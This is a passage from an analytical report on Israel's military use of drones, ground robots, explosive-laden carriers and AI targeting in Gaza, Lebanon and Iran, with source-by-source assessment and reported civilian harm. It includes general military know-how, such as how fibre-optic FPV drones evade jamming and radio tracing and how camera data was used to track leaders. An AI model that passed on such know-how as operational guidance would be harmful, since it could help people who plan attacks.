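Palestinians gave matching accounts. Mohammed, 27, went back to Khan Younis with other young men on 13 June 2025 to check on their homes, and a drone dropped an explosive that wounded some of them. Reem, from Shuja'iyya in Gaza City, said that quadcopters broadcast orders to leave and that she saw them set tents on fire. An IDF officer also told the Ynet analyst Ron Ben-Yishai that, after the evacuation of three neighbourhoods, anyone still there could "no longer be considered an 'uninvolved civilian'", although civilians do not lose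 their legal protection by ignoring an order to leave. Because the officer was defending the policy, his statement strongly supports the critics' account of it.

The IDF did not answer the magazine's detailed questions. After publication, it said it "categorically rejects" the allegation of intentionally harming uninvolved people. It said its orders explicitly prohibit shooting at them and that its own bodies would examine any alleged violations. Autel condemned any harm to civilians and said it had never sold drones to users in Israel. A week later, +972 Magazine reported that importers contradicted the company.

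Since the ceasefire of October 2025, drones have patrolled the Yellow Line, which separates the area under Israeli control from the rest of Gaza. Hijazi and Nassar (2026) call drones the main means of enforcing the line. They also report that a United Nations commission of inquiry found that the IDF's Kfir Brigade had killed two brothers, aged 9 and 10, in a drone strike as the boys gathered firewood more than 300 metres from any soldier. In September 2026 the Geneva-based group Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor accused Israel of deliberately killing civilians with drones during the ceasefire, according to Agence Media Palestine's *Euro-Med dénonce l’usage de drones par Israël* (2026).

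### Drones that carry guns

Palestinians have also described quadcopters that shoot bullets. Israeli companies make them. Michigan Public's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) describes a 2018 marketing video by Duke Robotics, whose drone adjusts for the recoil of the gun it carries. In the video, the company said it was already filling orders from Israeli forces. At about the same time, the Israeli Defense Ministry gave the press footage of soldiers firing a gun-carrying drone at a shooting range. Snopes (2024) reported that when a journalist asked about sniper drones in Gaza, a military spokesperson replied, "We do not comment on operational tools."

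*Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Costs of War project at Brown University, is the most detailed study of these weapons. Mimi Syed, an American emergency doctor, documented 18 children she treated for single gunshot wounds in Gaza in August and September 2024. In about 90 per cent of the cases, the people who brought the child in blamed a quadcopter.

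Her co-author Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist in the US Air Force, studied five of the cases. The bullets were 5.56-millimetre rounds, which Israeli forces use. Hamas's rifles usually fire different ammunition. In the three cases with scans, the bullet had entered at between 30 and 60 degrees, which is too steep for an ordinary sniper, according to the report. To fire down at 30 degrees from 100 metres away, a sniper would have to be almost 60 metres above the target.

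But a scan shows the bullet's angle through the body, which matches its angle to the ground only if the child was upright. A child who was bending down or falling could have the same wound from a level shot. The type of bullet does not identify a drone either, because Israeli infantry fire the same rounds from the ground. The medical evidence makes it likely that Israeli weapons hit these children, but most of the evidence that the weapons were flying comes from witnesses.

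One witness from outside Gaza partly supports them. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US special forces officer who guarded aid distribution sites in 2025, told the researchers that he regularly saw two Elbit drone models over the crowds. Depending on the mission, the drones carried a rifle, small bombs, loudspeakers or pepper spray. His account is evidence that the IDF used such drones, but not that they shot the children in Syed's cases. According to the report, it remains unclear how widely the IDF used them, and their use may have been experimental.

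Aiming is the most heavily automated part of such a weapon. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that makes aiming systems for rifles and robots, says its software calculates "where to aim and when to fire", according to Ynet's *War rewrote the rules*. The shooter marks a target, the computer tracks it and predicts its movement, and the gun fires when the barrel lines up. So the computer may set the moment of the shot after a person has chosen the target. This description of the product's capabilities does not show which weapons the IDF flew over Gaza.

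Syed and colleagues argue that a stable, low-flying gun with a good camera should in theory kill fewer bystanders than a bomb, so they blame the way the IDF used the drones rather than the technology. That fits S.'s testimony about people whom soldiers could see clearly. The IDF also let small infantry teams decide whether to shoot, far from the lawyers and senior officers who are supposed to review an air strike.

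### Larger drones and their crews

Israel's larger armed drones, such as the Hermes 450, can fly for many hours and usually take off from outside Gaza. Their crews have better sensors than an infantryman flying a small drone. Syed and colleagues write that militaries normally require more checks and higher-level approval for strikes by drones of this size.

A reserve major in the air force has questioned how well those checks worked. Slobodna Bosna's *IZRAELSKI OFICIR PROGOVORIO O GAZI* (2026) recounts an interview that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published on 10 September 2026. The major, whom Haaretz calls Nir, operated drones and commanded a strike cell attached to ground brigades until he left reserve duty that July. Nir said that when he asked an intelligence officer for targets to enter into the system, the officer replied, "You have two million targets in Gaza." Nir took this to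 mean that the IDF no longer clearly distinguished the population from the fighters.

Nir also said that the rules on the use of force had collapsed during the war, and ntv's *Israelischer Drohnenpilot enthüllt, wie wahllos in Gaza getötet wurde* (2026) noted that his account agreed with statements by Israeli intelligence staff. The single remark could still be a bitter joke, and nobody has heard the other officer's side. The German magazine Spiegel interviewed ten Israelis who had served in the war, some of whom flew drones. Mladina's *Navodilo je bilo* (2026), a Slovene version of the Spiegel article, takes its headline from an instruction to shoot at everyone you see.

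That month, the IDF repeated in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that people make its targeting decisions. The soldiers who flew drones do not dispute this, but they object to what those people decided, so keeping a human in control would not resolve their complaint.

### Bulldozers and tunnel robots

The IDF has long used the D9, a giant armoured bulldozer made by the American company Caterpillar, to open roads and knock down buildings. The driver sits high up in a slow machine at the front of an advance, and Hamas often attacked D9s, killing and injuring soldiers. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned manufacturer, makes RobDozer, a version with no driver on board. Egozi writes in *Hoshen Plan 2026-2030*, an article about the IDF's force-building plan, that the company's ground robots use AI and sensors to cross rough ground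 and let operators work from a safe place.

Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was ‘first robotics war’* describes a video of the IDF using such vehicles. Yaron Sarig, who leads the Defense Ministry's work on AI and autonomy, showed it at a conference in Tel Aviv. One scene showed what appeared to be a column of D9s and armoured carriers. In another, several unmanned carriers opened a route and smaller robots brought supplies. Sarig said the machines could work as a group and without satellite navigation. Because the video was edited, it cannot show how often a remote driver had to step in or how many vehicles got stuck.

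It is also difficult to say how much of Gaza's destruction driverless bulldozers caused. A remote-controlled D9 protects its operator but does the same damage to a house as one with a driver inside. In +972 Magazine's *‘Render it unusable’*, soldiers describe a systematic campaign to make the territory unliveable with bulldozers and explosives. Gaza's government media office counted more than 50,000 destroyed housing units in Rafah alone.

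Robots replaced soldiers in one of the war's most dangerous jobs, exploring Hamas's tunnels. Bob reported in *'First robotics war'* that the Defense Ministry said it had sent in many more robots than before. A small tracked robot can go round a bend where a bomb or a gunman may be waiting, and an attack there would destroy a machine instead of killing a soldier. Tunnel walls block radio signals, so the operator needs a cable, a chain of relays or a robot that can find its own way back.

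### Armoured carriers full of explosives

The M113 is a tracked armoured personnel carrier that Israel bought in large numbers from the United States in the 1970s. The IDF put thousands into storage because their thin armour no longer protected troops well enough. During the war, engineers packed some of them with explosives and blew them up next to buildings. These vehicles are more like very large bombs than robots, but residents of Gaza call them robots.

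*How Israel deployed exploding armored personnel carriers during Gaza City offensive* (2025), a Times of Israel article reposted by QOSHE, reports that the IDF added remote controls to the carriers and drove them in without a crew. Al Jazeera's *Israel’s exploding robots still terrorise Gaza neighbourhoods* (2025) instead describes soldiers dragging them into place with armoured bulldozers. The IDF may have used both methods, since towing would avoid converting a vehicle that can only be used once.

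Al Jazeera dates the first use of explosive-laden armored personnel carriers (APCs) to May 2024, in the Jabalia refugee camp. In July 2024, The National examined the wrecks of two M113 APCs and suggested that one had been used as a guided bomb and the other perhaps as an unmanned scout. In December, Ynet's *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* explained the method openly, after people as far away as Tel Aviv and Jerusalem heard the blasts. By June 2025 the method was standard procedure, and in September officers said its use had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post.

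Reuters' *How Israel's multi-ton truck bombs ripped through Gaza City* (2026) gives the fullest account. Three military experts estimated that each carrier held one to three tons of explosives, enough to bring down a multi-storey building and throw fragments hundreds of metres. At one site, the blast threw a track weighing hundreds of kilograms onto a roof.

Reuters counted about 650 buildings destroyed between 1 September and 11 October 2025 in and around Sabra and Tel al-Hawa, two districts of Gaza City, or about 16 a day. Air strikes and bulldozers were also destroying buildings there, and Reuters confirmed the use of explosive carriers at only two sites. Gaza's civil defence spokesman said the IDF set off hundreds of the carriers in the weeks before the ceasefire, up to 20 a day. Euro-Med had reported on 1 September that the carriers were destroying about 300 homes a day in Gaza City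 and Jabalia. The IDF did not answer a question about numbers, and neither estimate has been independently confirmed.

Hesham Badawi lost a five-storey house in Tel al-Hawa on 14 September, which left him and 41 relatives homeless. He said that he heard at least five carriers explode about five minutes apart and that nobody had warned the family. Residents, Israeli security sources and the Gaza authorities said that in most cases people had left after Israeli warnings. Reuters could not establish what the IDF was aiming at.

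Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended the method in August 2025, saying that Hamas had put explosives in "just about every single building" in the evacuated areas and that the carriers set off all the booby traps. Hamas denied planting them on such a scale. The dispute is hard to settle because the blast destroys houses with and without bombs in the same way. Only evidence from before the explosion, such as film from a scouting drone, could show which houses were booby-trapped, and the IDF did not give Reuters any.

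Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN Human Rights Office in the Palestinian territories, said that possible booby traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction. The IDF replied that it used what it called engineering equipment only for "essential operational purposes", reviewed targets before attacks and chose munitions to limit harm to civilians. The Israeli military historian Danny Orbach told Reuters that tunnels and booby traps made demolition necessary, and that an unprepared army had concluded there was no other way to fight.

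The IDF used the carriers partly to save soldiers, but an Israeli security source told Reuters that their use also grew when the United States held back its heaviest air-dropped bombs over concerns about Israel using them in residential areas. The United States also paused sales of D9 bulldozers in November 2024 because they were being used to demolish homes, and resumed them under President Trump. Israel was still trying to sell surplus M113s abroad in May 2025. It later cancelled the tender, which the source said allowed the IDF to turn more of them into bombs. If the source is right, American restrictions meant to reduce destruction in residential areas encouraged the IDF to find a cruder substitute.

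### The "first robotics war"

On 1 December 2025, Sarig called the conflict "the first robotics war" and said Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems across the battlefield". The text of his remarks, the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), mentions swarms of drones and agile ground robots but does not break down the total.

Most of the machines were probably small drones. Breaking Defense reported that Sarig also spoke of "tens of thousands of hours" of data from drone flights and "thousands of hours" from ground robots, which suggests much more flying than driving. If Israel had deployed 30,000 systems and collected 60,000 hours of data, each system would have averaged two hours of data. Either Israel recorded only some of the flights or many of the machines did not last long. The total number of machines may therefore include single-use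 weapons, such as loitering munitions, and replacements for lost drones.

The word "autonomous" is also an overstatement. A total in the tens of thousands almost certainly includes cheap quadcopters that soldiers fly by joystick. These steady themselves in the wind, but they do not search for or attack anything unless a person steers them. The number of autonomous weapons in the strict sense could be very small or even zero.

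It is also unclear whether Gaza was the first such war. Russia and Ukraine had both fitted Chinese camera drones with grenades before Israel did, and Ukraine acquired more than a million drones in 2024. Israel has a stronger claim to be the first to use heavy ground robots widely in a dense city. Sarig said that almost every unit had these robots, but he was promoting his own programme at an event attended by foreign officials and investors.

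### Saving soldiers' lives and making up for missing soldiers

Ribak said that in the IDF's last big offensive in Gaza City, a drone or robot met the enemy before the troops arrived, and that this saved countless lives. He gave no figures, and he was speaking as the new president of the Israeli arm of AITAN, a company that makes software for robotic weapons. Sending a machine first into tunnels or booby-trapped houses plausibly saved some soldiers' lives.

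The casualty figures do not show whether drones and robots have reduced soldiers' deaths. By late September 2026, the IDF had counted 970 soldiers killed since the war began (Ben Kimon, 2026, *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza*). No Israeli soldier had died in Gaza from mid-February until then, but the ceasefire is a more likely reason than robots. A useful test would compare searches of similar buildings and tunnels with and without a machine ahead of the soldiers. The IDF should have the records for this, but it has not published such a comparison.

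On 24 September 2026, sixteen days after Zamir announced the new branch, two reservists, Nadav Kali and Ofek Moalem, were flying drones from a post near Beit Hanoun when one crashed inside the post. It exploded as they approached, killing both men. The IDF suspended that model and began to investigate, among other things, whether interference with communications had caused the fault. The commander of the ground forces stopped the use of all attack drones for 48 hours, as reported in Israel National News' *Following the disaster in Gaza* (2026).

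Explosive carriers can fail in a similar way. They keep soldiers away from the planned explosion, but someone still has to approach any that don't go off. Residents who returned to northern Gaza after the ceasefire found some that had not exploded and did not know where others might be, Al Jazeera reported.

The other motive is a shortage of soldiers. Long wars on several fronts have worn out Israel's reservists, many of whom have left jobs and families for repeated tours, while most ultra-Orthodox men still do not serve. In 2025 an IDF personnel officer told a parliamentary committee that the military was short about 12,000 soldiers, including some 7,000 in combat roles. In July 2026, two months before he announced the branch, Zamir warned that the IDF was close to its minimum acceptable size. He did not mention the shortage in Haifa, so its influence on the decision is inferred, though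 likely.

It is less clear whether today's robots save manpower. Somebody has to fly, charge and arm each quadcopter, and a remote-controlled bulldozer still needs a driver. Drones probably save the most manpower in holding ground, because a few soldiers with drones can watch an area that would otherwise need many patrols. To replace many soldiers, the IDF would need each operator to control several machines.

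### One operator, many machines

Swarm control software lets one person direct a group of machines. To search a block of houses with ten drones, for example, an operator marks the block on a map rather than steering each drone. The software divides the block into ten parts, plans the routes and keeps the drones from colliding. If one drone has to land, the others take over its part. When a camera picks up what looks like an armed man, the software alerts the operator and can send a second drone to look from another side.

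JISS, a security think tank in Jerusalem, describes a swarm of ground robots in which one scouts, another carries weapons, a third relays radio signals and a fourth brings supplies or evacuates the wounded. It also describes a swarm whose robots have no fixed roles and attack together. The second kind is harder to stop by destroying one robot, but it may also be harder for the operator to predict.

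Elbit sells a system of this type called Legion-X, which it advertises as letting a few operators direct mixed groups of air and ground robots. It includes THOR, a small drone that takes off vertically. AITAN makes a similar claim about machines from different manufacturers and says its robotic systems have worked for more than 500,000 hours with IDF units and Israeli security agencies. Ribak said of the aim, "We don't want one person to operate one platform." These are sales claims, and AITAN's total does not show for how many of those hours one person controlled several machines.

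The IDF had flown drones in coordinated groups in May 2021, and Sarig included swarms in his list for the later war. But the soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine described one person steering one drone. Perhaps only special units used swarms, or the IDF may use the word "swarm" for any large number of drones.

Ribak insisted that with AITAN's technology "the human still makes the decision", but the more often operators have to decide, the less time they have to decide well. If 20 drones each report one suspicious person every ten minutes, the operator receives 120 alerts an hour and has 30 seconds for each. That is close to the 20 seconds an officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. A soldier who flies a single drone may watch a person for several minutes before attacking, although the testimony from Rafah shows that soldiers do not always use that time to find out who the person is.

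Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, told Arab News that AI lets a military carry out its existing procedures faster and on a larger scale. If an operator had to confirm that each person was armed before attacking, a swarm could give the operator more camera angles and less need to guess. Under the rules S. described, a swarm would let fewer soldiers enforce an unmarked line over a wider area.

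## The wars with Hezbollah and Iran

In 2026, Hezbollah attacked Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon with cheap drones, much as Israeli soldiers had been doing in Gaza. Hezbollah had attacked Israel on 2 March, days after Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. Later that month it released its first video of a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable hitting an Israeli tank, according to C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026).

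### Why jamming fails against a cable

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it using live video from its onboard camera. Hezbollah's FPV drones carry several kilograms of explosives, according to *The Drone Threat and FPV Drones* from INSS, a security think tank in Tel Aviv. Most FPV drones rely on radio to receive the pilot's commands and send back the video. A jammer cuts off the commands or the video by transmitting stronger noise on the same frequencies. The radio signal can also reveal where the pilot is, because receivers in several places can locate its source by measuring the direction it comes from.

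Hezbollah replaced the drone's radio with a glass fibre about as thick as dental floss, which unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Commands and pictures travel along the fibre as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them and there is no radio signal to detect or trace. The drone is also small and flies close to the ground, which makes it hard to detect on radar. The *Special Report* from the Alma Center, an Israeli institute that studies the northern border, concludes that cameras and microphones are the most realistic way to spot one, although they give less warning than radar.

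The cable also limits the drone, because a careless pilot can easily damage it and the drone can fly only as far as the spool allows. Ynet's *Cheap, lethal and hard to stop* puts the range at about 10 kilometres, while others say dozens. A military expert close to Hezbollah told C4ISRNET that each drone costs $300 to $400. But DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool alone had risen from $300 to about $2,500 by May. The lowest prices and the longest ranges therefore probably describe different drones, unless Hezbollah stocked up on cable before the price rose.

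*Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes Hezbollah's usual drone attack. Hezbollah first sends a drone to look for a target, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot flies an explosive drone into the target. In some attacks, three or more drones arrive one after another, and the later ones film the damage. None of this requires AI, and a person steers each drone until it hits.

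### The losses

In late April one drone killed Sgt. Idan Fuchs, and another killed a civilian, Amer Hujeirat, the same week. A single strike on an armoured cargo vehicle wounded 12 soldiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Hezbollah FPV drone danger causes alarm in Israel*. On 20 May a drone seriously wounded Col. Meir Biderman, the commander of the 401st Armoured Brigade, and injured a reserve officer. Another colonel took over the brigade on 7 June in a handover the IDF had scheduled before the attack, as The Jerusalem Post's *IDF names new 401st Brigade commander after predecessor wounded* reports.

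Drone attacks had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers since March, a third of all Israeli deaths in Lebanon in that time, CNN's Jeremy Diamond reports in *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*. The Institute for the Study of War attributes most of the IDF's deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June to FPV drones. The two figures are compatible because the first also covers the weeks of heavier fighting before the ceasefire, when other weapons caused more of the deaths.

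A spring report from the Alma Center counted more than 80 explosive drones launched in the preceding weeks, of which about 15 hit. At $400 each, 80 drones would cost $32,000, about the price of eleven of the Chinese camera drones that Israeli infantry flew in Gaza. The hit rate of nearly one in five is less reliable than the number of deaths, because the IDF can conceal a drone that misses much more easily than a soldier's death. The true rate may therefore have been lower. Yehoshua (2026) reports in *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* that in August the IDF confirmed a drone attack, in which nobody was hurt, after first concealing it on the orders of the head of its Northern Command.

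The drones also led many IDF units to operate at night, and Hezbollah responded by fitting thermal cameras to them. The Institute for the Study of War did not think the drones could force Israel out of Lebanon at the scale Hezbollah was using them that summer. Hezbollah reportedly had about 90 pilots in the south, working in small separate groups that rarely coordinated with its infantry. But it could add pilots quickly, since a Ukrainian drone pilot needs only three to five weeks of training.

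A new truce at the end of June paused most of the fighting, but attacks continued. In mid-August a drone struck a combat engineering force, seriously wounding an officer and two soldiers. By then Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures against Hezbollah's FPV drones, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026).

Israeli officers predicted in 2024 that Hezbollah would use fibre-optic drones, three Israeli officials told the New York Times, whose findings appear in An-Nahar's *Fiber-optic drones raise new battlefield challenge for Israel*. When the daily attacks began in April 2026, the army had still not adopted the protective nets that are routine in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told CNN that they had offered to help. Yaron Rosen, a former head of the IDF's cyber staff, said the military was "completely overwhelmed"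 by its other fronts, especially Iran. Rosen now chairs a company that sells drone detection software, but the timing of the attacks is consistent with his explanation.

### Nets, shotguns and AI-assisted rifles

The IDF began with simple measures, hanging hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting over vehicles and positions and buying pump-action shotguns. The shotguns' pellets spread out and can break a drone's propeller or cut its cable. The Jerusalem Post reported that each infantry platoon or tank crew is to include one soldier with a shotgun who watches for drones.

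The main AI-assisted weapon is a rifle sight. Drones are difficult to hit with an ordinary rifle because they move while the bullet is in flight. A bullet takes about a sixth of a second to travel 150 metres, and a drone crossing at 20 metres a second moves more than three metres in that time. The soldier has to aim that far ahead of a target that is often no larger than a dinner plate.

Smart Shooter's SMASH 3000 sight does this calculation for the soldier. A camera on the rifle sends pictures to a small computer, which picks out the drone and locks onto it. The computer then shows the soldier when a shot should hit. The Defense Ministry is also buying "smart trigger" systems for the same purpose. With all of these systems, the soldier still has to notice the drone, point the rifle at it and decide to shoot.

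Israeli soldiers first used a Smart Shooter sight in combat in Gaza, against Hamas drones, according to an AFP report in Dawn. A defence official told AFP that the sight made even "a blind soldier" a sniper. But a soldier still has to see a drone before aiming at it, and seeing it in time is the biggest problem in Lebanon. Shai Kurianski, the technology chief of Rosen's company, Airwayz, told CNN that soldiers usually notice a drone only when they hear it, three or four seconds before it arrives. At 20 metres a second, the drone is then 60 to 80 metres away. Kurianski wants to give soldiers 20 seconds of warning, which would mean alerting them when the drone is still 400 metres away.

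Israel had some of the technology to detect drones before the war. Ran Kochav, a former air defence commander, said that existing sensors could recognise the sound of propellers but that the IDF had not deployed them widely along the northern border (*Hezbollah adopts a new weapon*, Associated Press, in The Journal). Companies are now trying to combine microphones, cameras, radar and lasers, because each misses some drones.

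The ministry is also developing lasers, microwave weapons that burn out a drone's circuits, and interceptor drones that follow their target by themselves and throw a net over it. Some Israeli systems can be linked to automatic 30-millimetre cannons. Because there are only a few seconds to react, there is a strong practical case for letting such a system fire by itself. It would then meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, although its targets would be uncrewed. The most obvious risk is that it would shoot down one of the many Israeli drones in the same airspace, but a cannon's shells could also hit someone beyond the target.

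### A corps against low-flying drones

In October 2026, five weeks after Zamir announced the new branch, the journalist Amir Bohbot reported that the commander of the ground forces, Maj. Gen. Nadav Lotan, was setting up a corps to counter low-flying drones. According to the Jerusalem Post's *New IDF corps to be established to counter low-altitude drone threats*, the corps will start with five infantry battalions that guard the borders with Egypt and Jordan and the barrier in the West Bank. They will keep that job and take on drone defence. The tactical air defence unit that the IDF formed during the war will probably become the sixth battalion. The corps is also to have its own drone school.

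None of the five battalions chosen guards the Lebanese border, which is surprising if the corps is mainly a response to Hezbollah. Smuggling partly explains the choice, because heavy drones have been carrying weapons and drugs, dozens of kilograms at a time, across the borders that these battalions watch. The IDF also worries that armed groups will start using drones in the West Bank.

According to Bohbot's report, the corps will be under the ground forces. If the plan holds, the IDF's most direct organisational response to the drones that killed its soldiers in Lebanon will be outside the new branch, at least at first. Hezbollah's drones are therefore a weaker explanation for the branch than their timing suggests. Commanders may still have concluded from the drone attacks that unmanned warfare needed more attention.

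### AI targeting in Lebanon

Much less is known about AI targeting in Lebanon than in Gaza. Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that the IDF used American AI models to sift intelligence on Hezbollah as well as Hamas. This is good evidence that AI contributed to the work that led to strikes in Lebanon in 2024, but it does not connect AI to any particular strike. The chatbot that the IDF used after killing Hassan Nasrallah measured public reactions and did not look for targets.

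Some of Israel's most effective blows against Hezbollah did not depend on AI. In September 2024 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, detonated thousands of pagers it had filled with explosives, under a plan dating from 2014. ProPublica reported that, according to Hezbollah, the blasts killed 30 fighters and 12 civilians.

The evidence for 2026 is even thinner. Glitchwire, a minor website, describes an AI system behind Israeli strikes across Lebanon that cuts days or weeks of work to hours or minutes, but the claim needs a much better source. The fibre-optic drones gave the IDF a new reason to search large amounts of data quickly. It could not trace their pilots by radio, so it stepped up other intelligence work to find and kill the pilots.

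In August, after the attack on the engineers, the IDF killed Ali Samir al-Hajj Hassan, a Hezbollah battalion commander, in what it called a command post. His family was inside and was reportedly harmed. According to Crissy, the IDF said it had not aimed at the family and blamed Hassan for sheltering behind them in a military facility. Nothing in the account suggests that AI found him. As in Gaza, officers would have had to weigh the risk to his family however they had located him.

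### Iran, June 2025: sorting intelligence and smuggling drones

The most direct testimony about the use of AI in the war of June 2025 comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose people and sites to attack. He told the Associated Press that the latest AI helped Israelis sift quickly through the data they had collected. The work began in October 2024, a month before Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered plans for the attack.

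Officers first sorted possible targets into groups such as leadership, military, civilian and infrastructure. They then chose those they considered a threat to Israel, for example because of deep ties to the Revolutionary Guard, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles. The officer's task was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. He said people choose the targets and use AI to search faster. The Mossad also relied on spies to identify nuclear scientists and Guard members.

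The agency spoke to ten current and former officials and could not verify everything they said. One of them described a strike on an underground bunker that killed at least eight Guard members, including the head of the missile programme. This was apparently Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) cites a former senior officer who said that Hajizadeh died after Israel redirected a missile in flight because he had moved from an office to a nearby apartment. The two accounts are unlikely to both be right about where he was, which is a good reason to treat them with caution.

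The Mossad was largely responsible for the drones. It spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of quadcopters into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD. Ten present and former Israeli officials told ProPublica that teams of four to six recruits, from Iran and neighbouring countries, trained for about five months, some of them in Israel, on models of their targets. The officials said that at 3 a.m. on 13 June about 70 of the recruits attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones and missiles, and that the Israeli air force had supplied the list of air defence targets.

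A senior Israeli official said that the teams destroyed every anti-aircraft battery on their list. Iranian media said that the teams missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Israel flew over Iran for days without losing a plane, which fits the Israeli account better, although air strikes in 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. A quadcopter cannot fly from Israel to Tehran, but one smuggled into Iran can reach a radar from a hiding place a few kilometres away. People selected the targets in advance and fired the weapons, and no official described a drone that chose its own target.

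### The 2026 war: finding leaders and launchers

Israeli and American officers divided up the targets when they planned the attack of 28 February 2026, with Israel responsible for killing Iran's leaders. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searched the data Israel had gathered in Iran for clues to the leaders' locations. The data came from informants and from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet hubs. The officials called the platform one of the most important advances in espionage in a decade. Raz Zimmt, a former intelligence officer who now directs research on Iran at INSS, said more modestly that AI let Israel use data it had always been able to get but could never process.

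A senior Israeli defence official confirmed to NPR that hacked traffic cameras helped Israeli warplanes locate Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom they killed on the first day of the war (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026). Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* cites an earlier Financial Times report that algorithms used such footage to build a "pattern of life" for his bodyguards. Ynet's *The first AI war* adds that the software analysed the guards' shifts and routes to work.

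If a guard who parks near the same house every morning turns up at a different building with three colleagues, software can flag the change as a sign that the man they protect is on his way there. An analyst can then compare it with an intercepted message or a spy's report. In Khamenei's case, Israel had followed his meetings with his closest advisers for most of a year, and the CIA had a human source. The time of the attack was changed because of intelligence that the meeting on 28 February had moved from the evening to the morning. AI was one part of this work, and there is no good way to tell how much the operation depended on it.

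The intelligence was not always this accurate. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to meet to choose Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the strike was meant to stop the meeting, not to kill anyone. By the end of March the IDF counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed. More militant subordinates often replaced them, and the regime did not fall.

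AI also helped search for missile launchers that Iran kept moving. Kochav said in Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* that a drone might fly for ten hours and film a hidden launcher for one minute, which a tired operator could miss. If software flagged that minute and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other 599, an analyst would have to check about seven minutes of film instead of ten hours.

False alarms of this kind are also easier to catch than those reported about Lavender, because an analyst can often tell a launcher from a lorry on film, while a photograph doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group. In *New AI Division In IDF*, Isaac Ben He, a retired general from air force intelligence, also told Egozi that finding mobile launchers was a good use of AI.

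The report that comes closest to describing an autonomous weapon is one of the most weakly supported. According to The Spectator Australia, sources told the opposition broadcaster Iran International that on 11 March Israel attacked a Basij militia checkpoint in Tehran with small drones that were released from a larger one and used facial recognition. This is plausible, since in 2020 the Mossad killed an Iranian physicist with a remotely operated machine gun and AI-enhanced facial recognition, ProPublica reported. But it matters whether the drones in Tehran showed a match to an operator or attacked on their own, and a single account from unnamed sources cannot establish which they did.

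### Which systems were American

Many reports about AI in this war concern the Maven Smart System, American military software from Palantir. Maven reportedly helped American commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), includes Khamenei among the targets struck with Maven's help. That conflates the two militaries, because Israeli jets killed him, and Israel uses different software from the Americans, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines and war*. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear how, or how much, even the American military used Maven in Iran.

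The worst known mistake of the war was also American. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved. Reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. The strike is evidence about the dangers of fast targeting in general, but not about how carefully Israeli officers checked their own targets.

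Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest risk was that nobody checks the results of a strike, whether a person or a machine made the decision. IDF officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed in Gaza.

### Was human oversight missing?

Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, wrote that Israel appeared to be using AI "without any human oversight" in both Gaza and Iran. As an example, he cited Israel's bombing of Police Park, a Tehran park that he said had nothing to do with the police. He thought that AI had picked the park for its name and that nobody had checked. In *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Parsi and the journalist Jacob Ward, who said that the systems Israel built for Gaza were now "running over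 Iran".

Parsi's explanation is possible but unproven. His post does not show how the park got onto the target list, and a person with an old map or a poor translation could have made the same mistake. The claim that there was no oversight also goes further than the evidence from Gaza, where even the harshest witnesses described a check of about 20 seconds. On Ward's claim, Noon Post notes that nobody has confirmed which Israeli system was used in Iran. The IDF may well have reused parts of the Gospel or Lavender, but a tool trained on the phone habits of Gazans would need new data for Iran.

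A general from a friendly European country gave The Economist a narrower and more credible warning. He said that Israel had given decision-support systems more autonomy "to generate targets" than he would ever have been allowed to give them. Hvylya, a Ukrainian site, retold this as a comparison with American commanders, but the general was speaking about himself. His remark was about proposing targets and does not show that software ordered strikes, but it does show that he thought Israel relied unusually heavily on its machines.

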